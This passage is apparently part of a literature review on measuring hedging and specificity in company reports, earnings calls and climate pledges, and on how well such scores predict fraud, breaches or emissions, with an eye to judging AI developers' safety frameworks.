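The score is the number of listed words divided by the total number of words. In the invented sentence "We could delay a release depending on what our latest tests find," two of the 12 words, "could" and "depending", are weak modals, so it scores 2 ÷ 12, or 16.7%. "We will delay a release if a test finds a serious flaw" also has 12 words, but it scores zero for weak modals and 8.3% for strong ones, because of "will". Researchers normally score whole documents, where the shares are much smaller. A typical 10-K has about 20,000 words, of which about 86 would be weak modals at the average rate.

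Some researchers also give rare words more weight. In Loughran and McDonald's version, a word's weight in a report is:

weight = (1 + log of its count) ÷ (1 + log of the average word count in the report) × log(number of reports ÷ number of reports containing the word)

If a word appears ten times in a report and 90% of all reports contain it, its weight is 3.3 × 0.105, or about 0.35, leaving aside the middle term, which adjusts for length. A word that appears only once, but that just 1% of reports contain, gets a weight of 4.6. The weighting keeps a few common words from dominating the score, but it also gives very little weight to a hedge as common as "may".

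The lists have changed since 2011. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) gives the year each word was added to or removed from a category. Copies can also differ. The documentation for quanteda's *data_dictionary_LoughranMcDonald*, a version for a text-analysis program, reports 68 strong modal words and no weak ones, so a study that used that copy without checking it could find no weak modals in any company's reports.

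### Annual reports, lawsuits and weak controls

Loughran and McDonald scored 50,115 10-Ks from 8,341 companies and compared the scores with two outcomes. The first was a shareholder lawsuit alleging accounting fraud, either filed in the year after the report or covering the period when the company filed it. The second was the company disclosing, within 18 months of the report, a material weakness in internal controls, meaning a flaw in its checks that could let a serious accounting error through. The tests controlled for company size, industry and other characteristics.

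| List | Fraud lawsuits (585 cases) | Control weaknesses (708 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | More likely, but only with rare-word weights | More likely, but only with rare-word weights |
| Weak modal | No significant link | No significant link |
| Strong modal | No significant link | More likely, with or without weights |

Weak modals, the words closest to plain hedging, predicted neither outcome. The uncertainty list predicted both, but only with one of the two scoring methods. Strong modals had the most consistent link to bad outcomes in the table, which contradicts the idea that firm language is a good sign. Companies with problems may write more about what they must and will fix. Loughran and McDonald had no clear prediction for these tests, since a troubled company might either admit its problems or try to disguise them.

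Share prices also moved in the same direction after hedged and firm language. Companies whose reports had more uncertainty, weak modal or strong modal words had lower returns over the four days from filing and more volatile share prices over the following year. The difference in returns was small. A report with one standard deviation more weak modals was followed by a return about 0.13 percentage points lower, compared with a standard deviation of 6.8 points for these returns.

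In *IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language*, Loughran and McDonald (2013) studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Companies whose first filing contained more uncertain text changed their offer price more before the sale, had a larger jump in share price on the first day, and had more volatile shares afterwards. A first-day jump means the company sold its shares for less than investors were willing to pay. These findings fit the idea that vague text makes a company harder to value, but they aren't evidence of misconduct.

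### Plain-speaking and vague chief executives

Some people hedge more than others, whatever the state of the business. To separate that habit from real uncertainty, *CEO Clarity* (Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses 105,399 earnings calls by 6,056 chief executives of US companies between 2003 and 2015. The chief executive's prepared presentation and answers to analysts concern the same business on the same day, but the answers are partly improvised.

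The researchers measured the share of uncertainty words in each chief executive's answers. They then used a regression to remove the part explained by hedging in the presentation, hedging in the analysts' questions and the company's recent results. They treated the part of the remainder that stayed constant across a person's calls as that person's style. Chief executives one standard deviation clearer than average used less than half as many uncertainty words as those one standard deviation vaguer than average.

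Investors and analysts reacted more strongly to earnings news from chief executives who spoke clearly. The median firm's market value rose by about $77 million when it replaced its chief executive with one who was clearer by one standard deviation. But companies run by clear speakers did no better on standard measures of operating performance.

In 1,578 cases where one chief executive succeeded another, hedging in the company's presentations stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.46), while hedging in answers changed more (0.26). For the 68 chief executives who moved between companies, hedging stayed more similar in answers (0.43) than in presentations (0.22). Hedging in prepared text therefore seems to depend more on the company than on the person speaking, while the opposite seems true of answers. This is relevant to written commitments, which are also prepared text.

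A safety framework is a prepared text that several people review, so some of its hedging may be house style. A difference between two developers' hedging scores could therefore reflect their styles, their intentions or both. Comparing successive versions of one developer's framework would reduce this problem.

### What executives said before restating their accounts

*Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) is the most direct test of whether language reveals misconduct. It uses 29,663 transcripts of earnings calls from September 2003 to May 2007. A call was labelled "deceptive" if the company later had to correct the results it discussed and the correction showed signs of being serious, under four increasingly strict definitions. The strictest required an SEC enforcement release charging the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement.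 The label assumes that the chief executive and finance chief knew the figures were wrong.

A statistical model then used 19 language measures, mostly counts of words in categories such as negation, anxiety and certainty, to estimate how likely each call was to be deceptive. Larcker and Zakolyukina repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the calls and tested it on the remaining tenth. They reported the chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen deceptive call as more likely to be deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would give 50%. The chance ranged from 57% under the loosest definition of deception to 63% under the strictest for chief executives, and from 58% to 67% for finance chiefs.

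These results were better than guessing and at least as good as those of models built on accounting figures, but they would not justify accusing anyone. Under the strictest definition, 275 of the 16,032 finance chiefs' calls were deceptive. If an investigator flagged the tenth of calls with the highest scores, they would catch about 75 of the deceptive calls and also flag about 1,500 truthful ones. Fewer than one in 20 flagged calls would be deceptive, because deception is rare.

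Hedging contributed little to this result. Chief executives' use of tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" was not significantly associated with deception. When finance chiefs used 19 more of these words in a call of typical length, the odds of deception were 17% to 22% higher under the three looser definitions, but not significantly different under the strictest. Finance chiefs' use of certainty words such as "always" and "never" was also associated with higher odds, by 30% to 45% under the same three definitions, although Larcker and Zakolyukina had expected deceivers to use fewer of them. Their 2010 working paper had reported that deceptive chief executives used significantly fewer certainty words, but the association was no longer significant in the published version.

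Other language was a stronger sign of deception than hedging. For both groups, the odds of deception were roughly twice as high when speakers appealed to what everyone knows, including with the phrase "you know". Deceptive chief executives also used more words such as "fantastic" and fewer words that expressed anxiety.

Like hard-to-read annual reports, even the successful signals came after the misstatement, so they could help to detect it but not to predict it.

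### Why a word list misfires

A word list scores each word regardless of context. "The model may fail" expresses a possibility, "the board may stop a release" grants a power, and "the company published its results in May" gives a date, but a program that ignores capital letters counts "may" as a hedge in all three. This could matter a good deal, because "approximately", "believe" and "may" made up 38% of all the uncertainty words in the presentations that Dzieliński and colleagues studied.

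"Will" causes similar trouble. It is a promise in "we will publish the results", a forecast in "sales will grow", and part of a refusal in "we will not publish the results". Loughran and McDonald adjusted for a nearby "not" only when they counted positive words. The White House's wording on board committees, which says companies "will aim" to hold a meeting, would also score as firm.

A hedged statement can still be specific. On a 2009 earnings call, an analyst asked Collectors Universe, which authenticates collectible coins, how much of its coin revenue came from gold coins. The finance chief answered, "It's probably somewhere around 20%." Despite "probably" and "somewhere", that answer is far more specific than "a healthy share", which contains no obvious hedge. Hedging scores therefore can't substitute for specificity scores.

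Many hedges are honest. Chief executives used more uncertainty words during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when the future was harder to predict. US securities law also encourages hedging by giving companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. A company may therefore sound evasive because it followed legal advice, even if it has nothing to hide.

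Companies can also learn which words count against them. Loughran and McDonald made their lists long partly because managers could easily avoid a short one. But the lists consist of single words, so they miss phrases such as "where feasible" and "as appropriate", the second of which appears in the Seoul commitments and some safety frameworks.

### Programs that read the surrounding words

Researchers can label example sentences by hand and train a program, called a classifier, to label the rest, instead of counting words from a list. Larcker and Zakolyukina describe a 2010 study by Li that used a simple classifier to judge the tone of forward-looking statements in company filings. More positive statements were associated with better later performance, while tone scores from three general-purpose dictionaries showed no such link.

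Li's kind of classifier still treats a sentence largely as a collection of words. Newer language models interpret each word in context, so they can often tell the month "May" from the verb "may". *Impact of news sentiment and topics on IPO underpricing* used one such model, BERT, to classify the tone of news about companies going public, partly to avoid choosing a vocabulary subjectively. However, people still choose the labels for the training examples, and those choices are harder to inspect than a published word list.

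For commitments, the more useful classifiers come from research on contracts. They label "the tenant shall pay rent" as an obligation, "the tenant shall not sublet" as a prohibition, and "the tenant may keep a cat" as a permission. In 2018 Ilias Chalkidis, Ion Androutsopoulos and Achilleas Michos trained neural networks to find obligations and prohibitions in contracts. The network that read each sentence along with the rest of its section did better than one that read each sentence alone, because contracts often put "the supplier shall not" in one line and the forbidden acts in a list below it.

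Abhilasha Sancheti and colleagues released a set of labelled contracts in 2022 that also recorded whom a clause binds. "The landlord may enter with notice" is a permission for the landlord, and the tenant has to accept it. The same distinction matters in a safety framework, since a sentence that gives a company's leaders the power to approve a release doesn't oblige them to do anything. Both projects measured how well programs matched human labels, but not whether the parties kept to their contracts.

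### Hedged forecasts and hedged promises

None of the hedging studies above scored a set of promises and then checked whether companies kept them. They scored annual reports, share prospectuses and earnings calls, which mostly describe the past or forecast the future. The nearest they come to studying agreements is a 2017 study by Ertugrul and colleagues, summarised by Dzieliński and colleagues. Companies whose 10-Ks had more uncertain and weak modal words accepted stricter loan terms and faced a greater risk of a later share price crash. The loan terms show how lenders responded to these companies, but the study did not test whether the companies honoured them.

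Hedges also serve a different purpose in promises than in forecasts. A company that says "profits may fall" is expressing doubt about something it doesn't fully control, while one that says "we may pause training" is leaving itself free to choose. So even if hedged forecasts reliably came before bad results, hedged promises would not necessarily come before bad conduct.

Compliance is also harder to measure, because nobody can break a promise that "we may pause training". Counting such promises as kept will make hedging correlate with better compliance, while excluding them will limit the results to firmer promises.

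## How is specificity scored in company reports, and what does it predict?

Counting hedges measures how firmly a company speaks, but not how much detail it gives. Accounting researchers have a separate score for detail, designed for Item 1A of the 10-K, where the SEC has required companies to describe their main risks since December 2005. Critics have long called this section generic. Companies choose the wording, and much of it would fit almost any business. An SEC reviewer once told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that its warning about the value of its pension assets was "too broad and generic".

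### Counting names and figures

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, turned that complaint into a number. They reasoned that a sentence naming real things is hard to copy into another company's report. Their software marks seven kinds of item: the names of people, places and organisations, plus percentages, sums of money, times and dates. The score is then:

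Specificity = number of marked items ÷ number of words in the risk section

The word count leaves out stop words, common words such as "our" and "for". The first three sentences scored in the table come from the paper, and the fourth is invented.

| Sentence | Marked items | Score, all words | Score without stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" | 2 (China, Microsoft) | 2 ÷ 9 = 22% | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
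| "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| "Our firm has borrowed $100,000 from Microsoft" | 2 ($100,000, Microsoft) | 2 ÷ 7 = 29% | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| "We buy steel, rubber and lead from a single supplier" | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The first two sentences could describe the same business, and the score separates them as intended. An investor could learn from the fourth which prices to watch, but the software counts nothing in it because steel, rubber and lead aren't names. This happens in real reports too. The manufacturer Tennant listed almost the same materials in its 2010 risk section, which Hope and colleagues reprint as an example of low specificity. Their example of high specificity comes from Williams Controls, which made parts for heavy trucks and reported that Volvo accounted for 17% of its 2007 sales.

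The average risk section had about five marked items per 100 words, compared with 19 in the rest of the 10-K. Between 2006 and 2011, the average section grew from 4,193 words to 6,051, while its specificity score fell from 5.57% to 5.22%. Companies responded to pressure for better risk reporting mostly by writing more.

Companies with specific risk sections were barely more specific elsewhere in the same report (correlation 0.11). Specificity therefore seems to depend on the subject as much as on the company, and a single score for a long document can hide large differences between its parts.

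### Checking the score against human readers

Hope and colleagues tested whether the software measures what people mean by "specific". They drew 95 risk sections evenly from five bands of the score and asked accounting students, some of them doctoral students, to rate the sections from 1 to 5. The average rating fell steadily from the top band to the bottom. The 94 ratings that came back had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's score, so the score accounts for about a quarter (0.51²) of the variation in the ratings.

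Even that agreement may overstate the software's accuracy, because the students had instructions that led them to look for the things it counts. The instructions defined specific text broadly, as information that couldn't apply to other firms, but illustrated the five levels with invented sentences about competition. The level 5 sentence named Google, the United States, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, and gave a share of profit. Each lower level dropped names or figures, until level 1 mentioned only "the firm" and its rivals. Students who had seen only the definition might have agreed with the software less often.

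### What investors and analysts do with specific text

The main tests used 14,865 company-years of 10-K filings from 2006 to 2011. When the risk section was more specific, the share price moved more, in either direction, in the three days around the filing. The tests ignored direction because a precise warning can be better or worse than investors feared. The effect was small. A specificity score one standard deviation higher went with a price move about 0.08 percentage points larger, compared with an average move of 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker.

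Hope and colleagues tested whether companies that write specifically are simply those whose shares always jump when they file. They matched each company's 2006 score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A existed. The link disappeared, which suggests that the text itself mattered. Sums of money and dates contributed most to the effect. Names of people, places and organisations had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

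The analyst tests used forecasts from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which requires its analysts to forecast a share price for a good case and a bad case as well as the one they expect. If an analyst expects $100 and gives $130 and $70 for the other two, the spread is 60%. An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wider spread when the price later lands further from the expected one. In 627 company-years, analysts' spreads followed this pattern for companies in the top fifth for specificity but not for those in the bottom fifth.

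These outcomes are all readers' reactions. They suggest that specific text tells investors and analysts something useful, but a company could describe a risk exactly and do nothing about it. Hope and colleagues also assume that companies can leave details out but can't publish false ones, which may be reasonable for filings covered by securities law but is a much less safe assumption for voluntary promises.

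In the controlled experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, specific text made people more willing to invest when it described the causes of a risk, and less willing when it described the consequences. For example, a company might explain exactly why a factory could flood, or exactly how much a flood would cost. Detail about causes made the risk feel more knowable, while detail about consequences made it feel less so. A company that wants to reassure investors therefore has a reason to be precise about causes and vague about consequences.

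### Companies with something to protect

Proprietary costs, the harm a company suffers when competitors use what it discloses, are the usual explanation for vague reports by companies with nothing embarrassing to hide. Hope and colleagues estimated these costs from research and development spending as a share of assets, and found that companies with a higher share wrote less specific risk sections.

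The researchers then split the sample into companies that reported research spending and companies that reported none. Specificity had a statistically significant link with share prices and trading volume only among companies that reported none. The difference between the two groups was itself significant for trading volume but not for prices, which weakens the evidence from the split. Still, AI developers spend heavily on research, so they resemble the group in which the researchers found no statistically significant link.

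Specific cybersecurity disclosures could help attackers. Since December 2023, the SEC has required companies to add a section to their annual reports, Item 1C, on how they manage cybersecurity risk and who oversees it. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied 3,440 of these sections from reports filed in 2024. Larger companies wrote differently from smaller ones, and companies tended to follow their peers. Neither a company's past cyber incidents nor known weaknesses in its IT systems had a detectable influence on how specific its section was. Investors and analysts hardly reacted to the new sections.

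Haapamäki and Sihvonen note that a company might keep a section vague for sensible security reasons, because details could show an intruder where to start. The four industry experts they interviewed also attributed vagueness to fear of lawsuits. Details about how an AI developer protects its model weights could help intruders in the same way, so a low specificity score on that subject is poor evidence of neglect.

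### Do security warnings foretell breaches?

A few studies test whether the text predicts a later event, not just how readers react to it. *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013) compared companies' warnings about information security with later press reports of breaches. A program using the wording of the warnings could tell breached companies from others about 77% of the time.

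An earlier working paper by the same researchers, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), sets out the method. They found 62 listed companies with breaches reported between 1997 and 2008, and randomly picked another 62 that had none. The companies' annual reports contained 77 security warnings. For the breached companies, the researchers used the report before each breach. A program sorted the warnings into four clusters by vocabulary. A decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, then linked each cluster to whether the company had a breach.

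Warnings that used words such as "implement", "prevent" and "act" mostly came from companies without a reported breach. About 80% of the warnings in the other group, where the typical words were nouns such as "disaster", "failure" and "interruption", came from breached companies. This is the closest research on company reports comes to showing that it matters whether a text states what the company does. The named-entity score would not capture this difference, because "implement" is neither a name nor a figure.

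The sample was small, though. The program classified 48 of 62 warnings correctly, while guessing "breach" every time would have been correct for 35. The researchers also tried different numbers of clusters and kept the one with the fewest errors, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it would be on new data. Half of their companies had suffered a breach, a far higher share than in real life. If 2% of companies had a reported breach in a given year, and the program made errors at the same rates, only about one in 17 of the companies it flagged would have had a reported breach that year.

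Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that a regulator can weaken this kind of signal. Before October 2011, when the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks, companies that included a cybersecurity warning were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards the link was no longer significant, perhaps because the guidance encouraged companies to include a warning whatever their level of risk. The selection argument predicts this when a regulator pushes every company to make the same kind of statement.

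Companies that wrote longer warnings also had more incidents later, according to research by Li and colleagues described in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures* (Adams and Moore, 2025). The companies that wrote more therefore seem to have faced more risk. If the same held for AI safety, the developers that wrote most about a danger might be the ones most exposed to it, and a longer document would not be a sign of better conduct.

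Two larger projects also predicted future cyberattacks from company text. Florackis, Louca and colleagues scored each company by how closely its risk section resembled those of companies that had already suffered a major cyberattack. Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023), in *Cyber Risk*, scored earnings calls from 13,000 companies in 85 countries. Both scores measure exposure to attacks. A bank can attract constant attacks and defend itself well, so an attack is weak evidence about whether a company did what it said it would.

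Companies don't necessarily write better warnings after something goes wrong. Adams and Moore describe a 2022 study by Peng and Li of companies that had cyber incidents between 2013 and 2016. The companies disclosed more afterwards, but the study found no evidence that the quality of the disclosure changed. Adams and Moore also distrust simple counts, because companies repeat the same statements year after year, so they sorted by hand 7,681 statements from 61 companies hit by ransomware.

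### Boilerplate is two different things

People use "boilerplate" both for text that is vague and for text that a company shares with its competitors. Cazier, McMullin and Treu separate the two in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018). They measure vagueness with the named-entity count and shared text with three-word phrases, such as "could adversely affect".

A three-word phrase counts as common if it appears in 10% to 90% of the risk sections in an industry. A sentence counts as standardised if at least a tenth of its three-word phrases are common, or if at least ten are. A 22-word sentence contains 20 overlapping three-word phrases, so two common ones are enough. The score is the share of the section's words that are in standardised sentences.

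The two measures had a correlation of 22%. A company can write a vague sentence that nobody else has used, or a specific one by putting its own figures into a competitor's template.

Cazier and colleagues looked to court rulings to explain why companies keep writing boilerplate that investors and the SEC dislike. They studied 144 shareholder lawsuits over forecasts, in which judges ruled on whether the company's warnings were good enough to earn legal protection. Judges were less likely to find the warnings inadequate when the risk section was longer or less specific. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness lowered the probability of an adverse ruling by 13.7%, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6%. Standardised phrasing made no significant difference.

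This result runs against the official guidance, which asks for short, specific warnings. The reason judges gave most often for calling a warning inadequate was that it left out an important risk, and a vague warning covers more risks. Some judges also seem to treat length as a sign of effort. One who dismissed a case against Motorola noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. The study can't prove that vagueness caused the favourable rulings, since the vaguer sections may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

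The SEC's reviewers behaved differently from the judges. They were less likely to send a letter criticising a risk section when its phrases were common in the industry, but the effect was tiny, at about 0.5%. Once the researchers accounted for standardised phrasing, specificity had no significant link with receiving a letter. Yet lack of specificity was the most common complaint in the 200 letters the researchers read. Reviewers seem to choose which companies to write to by looking for text that stands out, and then ask for more detail once they are writing.

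The law in these cases generally favored broad wording, so lawyers have reason to cut detail from warnings as well as from promises. Leaving a detail out can still be risky. In 2015 shareholders sued the furniture retailer Wayfair because its discussion of competition had not named its rival Overstock.

The SEC may change these incentives. In February 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked whether risk sections exist to tell investors what worries managers or to protect companies from lawsuits. According to Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform*, one idea was a shared set of risks, published separately from companies' own reports. That would remove much of the standard text and make what companies still wrote about themselves easier to judge.

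### When the wording changes

When companies reuse text from earlier reports, any changes stand out. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen used this in *Lazy Prices* (2020). They measured how similar each US company's quarterly and annual reports were to its own earlier ones, using filings from 1995 to 2014.

One measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. If a company changes "We will test every model before release" to "We may test every model before release", the two versions share six of eight distinct words, so the similarity is 75%.

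Companies that changed their reports more went on to have lower profits and a higher risk of bankruptcy. Investors barely reacted when the reports came out, and the bad news reached share prices only over the following months. In the strongest version of the test, buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot would have earned 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk. Changes to the risk section, or to passages about lawsuits or senior executives, were especially informative.

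This is probably because repeating last year's text is easier than changing it. Lawyers have the most reason to insist on changes when there is a new problem to disclose.

AI developers also revise their safety frameworks, so the method would be easy to apply to them. But similarity scores measure how much a text has changed, not in which direction. If the company in the example had kept "will" and replaced "release" with "launch", the score would also be 75%, even though the substance would be the same. Developers may also revise a framework because they have learned something. *Lazy Prices* looked at profits, share prices and bankruptcies, not whether companies kept their promises.

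### Programs that grade promises

Newer tools are meant to grade promises directly. Shivashankar Subramanian, Trevor Cohn and Timothy Baldwin (2019) used more than 12,000 sentences from Australian parties' manifestos for eleven federal elections. People labelled each sentence on a scale from rhetoric to detailed pledges, and the researchers trained neural networks to predict the label.

Their method is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the labels by specificity. Training penalises a program less for mistaking a detailed pledge for one a step less detailed than for mistaking it for rhetoric. An ordinary classifier would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. The ordinal method suits specificity, which comes in degrees, better than a simple split into specific and vague. It also judges the whole sentence, so a pledge could in principle score well without containing a proper name. The researchers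 used the scores to study parties' ideologies and priorities, not to find out which pledges the parties kept.

Another project sounds closer to a test of compliance. SemEval is a recurring competition in which teams build programs for the same language task, and Task 6 in 2025 was called PromiseEval. It used companies' reports on environmental, social and governance matters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each passage, a program had to decide:

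- whether it contains a promise;
- whether it offers evidence to support the promise;
- how clearly the evidence relates to the promise;
- when a reader could check the result.

These tasks overlap with the questions about acts, evidence and dates used to judge whether a commitment is specific. A "cheap talk" index of climate commitments likewise uses a program trained to tell specific pledges from vague ones. But the evidence in PromiseEval comes from the company's own report. If a company promises to cut waste and says it has set up a recycling team, that statement can count as evidence even if the team doesn't exist. The competition scores programs on how well their answers match human labels, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the companies kept their promises.

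## Do companies with specific climate pledges cut emissions more?

Climate pledges are the closest corporate parallel to AI developers' safety commitments. Many are voluntary, and they range from exact targets to vague aspirations. Researchers can also compare a company's pledge to cut greenhouse gases with its later emissions.

Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from their own sites and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity they buy. Scope 3, the hardest to measure, covers the rest of the value chain, such as suppliers' factories and customers' use of products.

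### An index of cheap talk

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) use "cheap talk" to mean climate commitments that lack specifics, a narrower meaning than economists give it. They scored 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World index, which lists about 1,500 large companies.

Their tool is ClimateBERT, a language model trained on about two million paragraphs of news, research abstracts and company reports. It marks the passages that contain a climate commitment, then sorts these into specific ones, which give something numerical or quantifiable, and non-specific ones. The score is:

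Cheap-talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

If a report contains 20 commitments and 13 are non-specific, its index is 65%. If the company adds five more non-specific commitments the next year, the index rises to 72%, although the company has withdrawn nothing. A company whose only commitment is to replace 40 light bulbs by June would score zero, because the index measures the share of commitments that are non-specific and doesn't account for how ambitious they are.

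The model's "commitment" label also covers climate actions, so a passage about solar panels a company has already installed can count as a commitment. Bingler and colleagues chose a language model over a keyword list partly because companies adjust their wording when they know software will score it. They chose annual reports because these are legally binding, which gives companies more reason to be accurate than in sustainability reports.

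In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues reported that climate commitments rose by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while vague commitments rose by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

### Vague companies and their emissions

Bingler and colleagues compared each company's index with the growth in its emissions, using regressions that controlled for the company's country and for conditions in its sector that year. In the table, a positive estimate means emissions grew faster at companies with vaguer commitments. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no link. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

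| Period | Emissions | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | Scopes 1 and 2 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| 2010–2020 | Total | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| 2017–2020, first version | Scopes 1 and 2 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 2017–2020, first version | Total | 0.32 | 0.0003 |
| 2017–2020, second version | Scopes 1 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 2017–2020, second version | Total | 0.32 | 0.0005 |

Over the whole period, there was no significant link between vagueness and emissions growth. From 2017 to 2020, total emissions grew faster at vaguer companies in both versions of the regression, but the link with Scope 1 and 2 emissions was significant in only one. Since those four years are part of the longer period, the link before 2017 was probably absent or reversed. The strongest regression explained only about 7% of the variation in emissions growth, and part of that came from country, sector and year, so the index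 would tell an investor little about any one company.

These estimates come from Bingler and colleagues' presentation slides, so the published figures may differ. The slides' conclusion that "cheap talkers increase emissions more" is broader than the table supports. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) summarises the published article as finding that cheap talk correlates with higher emissions growth. "Correlates" is the right word, but the summary doesn't mention that the link appears only in the later years in the slides.

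Timing is another problem, because the regressions pair each report's index with the change in emissions over the year the report covers. Even the positive results therefore show only that vague reports accompany rising emissions, not that they come before them.

In their one test of whether the index predicts later outcomes, Bingler and colleagues found that companies with a higher index had slightly more negative news about environmental incidents the following year. The difference was significant from 2017 to 2020 but only marginally significant over the whole period. They also found that companies with more bad news had vaguer commitments in the same year. Long-running pollution problems at some companies could explain both patterns, and a news story about a spill doesn't show whether the company kept its climate promises.

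### What an emissions total can hide

The strongest result depends on total emissions, the less reliable of the two measures. The data provider supplies both company-reported figures and its own estimates. According to *Can we Trust Banks Emission Data* (2025), earlier research found low correlations between providers' figures, and the methods are especially unclear for Scope 3, the part of total emissions outside Scopes 1 and 2.

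Estimated emissions can create a false link between how vague a company's reports are and how much it emits. Suppose a data provider fills a gap by multiplying a company's sales by the average emissions per dollar of sales in its industry. A company whose sales grow by 10% will then appear to emit 10% more, even if its suppliers have switched to clean power. If fast-growing companies also write vaguer reports, the index will appear to track emissions when it is tracking sales growth.

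Reported emissions can mislead too. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) point out in *Measuring climate credibility?* that a company can lower its reported emissions by selling a polluting business, without reducing pollution. An expanding company can emit more in total while emitting less per unit of output.

Chortareas and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the comparison used. They divided each company's emissions growth by how often its executives had mentioned climate topics on the previous year's earnings calls, then tested whether this ratio was correlated with the share of the company's debt owed to banks. The correlation was significant when they compared companies within an industry. When they used the same observations to compare each company with itself over time, the estimate shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer significant, so lasting differences between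 companies apparently produced most of the correlation. Bingler and colleagues' emissions regressions compare different companies and don't include this check, so such differences could also explain some of their result.

### Disclosure schemes and investor pressure

Bingler and colleagues also tested whether three climate initiatives went with more specific commitments.

| Initiative | What it involves | Link with the cheap-talk index, 2010–2020 |
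|---|---|---|
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures | Companies publicly support its recommendations on what to report | 3 to 4 points higher |
| Science Based Targets initiative | An outside body checks a company's emissions target against climate science | None |
| Climate Action 100+ | Investors press selected companies directly | 4 to 6 points lower |

Companies that voluntarily supported better disclosure tended to make vaguer commitments, though this association was weaker from 2017 to 2020. Companies under investor pressure tended to make more specific ones in both periods. In their summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues wrote that engagement "compels" companies to be specific, but the regressions can't establish that, because Climate Action 100+ chose which companies to press and concentrated on very large emitters, which may write differently even without pressure.

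Companies with science-based targets published annual reports that were no less vague than other companies' reports. This is odd, because a science-based target is about as specific as corporate climate promises get, with a number, a date and an outside check. The index may therefore reflect how a company writes more than how specific its most important promise is.

Companies can also make their wording more specific without lowering emissions. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* reports a 2025 lecture by the economist Marcin Kacperczyk, who had studied 22 global banks that made science-based climate commitments. After committing, the banks reduced credit to high-emission borrowers, while other banks did not. The borrowers issued more environmental policies and statements but left their operations largely unchanged.

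### Who writes specifically?

Hassani and colleagues expected the heaviest polluters to write the vaguest reports, as they should if vagueness is a sign of bad conduct. They applied Bingler and colleagues' classifiers to 828 companies listed in the United States, using one recent report per company, usually from 2023 or 2024. They counted a report as specific if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs were specific, and 77.6% of the reports met that standard.

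Hassani and colleagues found specific reports at 66.3% of the companies with the lowest Scope 1 emissions and at all of those with the highest, the opposite of what they expected. They still count their hypothesis as supported because the highest emitters were less likely to set ambitious targets, but the part about specificity failed.

Company size explains some of this. Large companies emit more, and they have more staff to write reports and more outsiders reading them. Among the companies with the highest market value, 95.2% had specific reports, compared with 68.5% of those with the lowest. The data include only one report per company, so they can't be used to tell whether companies with specific reports later cut emissions, but ranking the companies by specificity would put many of the biggest polluters near the top.

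*Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022) examines what companies did after talking about climate. The version revised in March 2026 covers 4,921 companies around the world from 2002 to 2024. The researchers measured how much managers talked about climate on earnings calls, then removed the part that a company's circumstances would explain, because an oil company has to discuss climate more than a software company does.

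Companies with more of this extra talk later reduced their carbon dioxide emissions. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to analysts, and in sectors where technology already exists to cut emissions soon. In energy and similar industries, the cuts came only over longer periods. An earlier version of the paper, by Dzieliński and colleagues, reported that after the 2015 Paris climate agreement only the answers still predicted changes in emissions, perhaps because climate talk had become routine in prepared remarks.

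This is better evidence of prediction than the cheap-talk index, because the talk came before the cuts. But it measures how much managers talked, not how specific they were. A manager who spoke at length about "our climate journey" would score higher than one who gave a target and a date in a single sentence. The finding on unscripted answers is also discouraging for anyone hoping to score safety frameworks, which consist entirely of prepared text.

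Tone may matter as well. *Do banks practice what they preach?* (Gambacorta, Polizzi and colleagues, 2023) matched euro-area banks' reports with records of their loans. Banks that disclosed more about the environment lent less to polluting companies, but only if their reports had a negative tone. Banks whose reports had a positive tone lent more to polluters.

### Which targets do companies meet?

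Text scores cover every kind of climate statement. Other studies cover only formal emissions targets, which have a number and a date, so they are all fairly specific and differ mostly in ambition.

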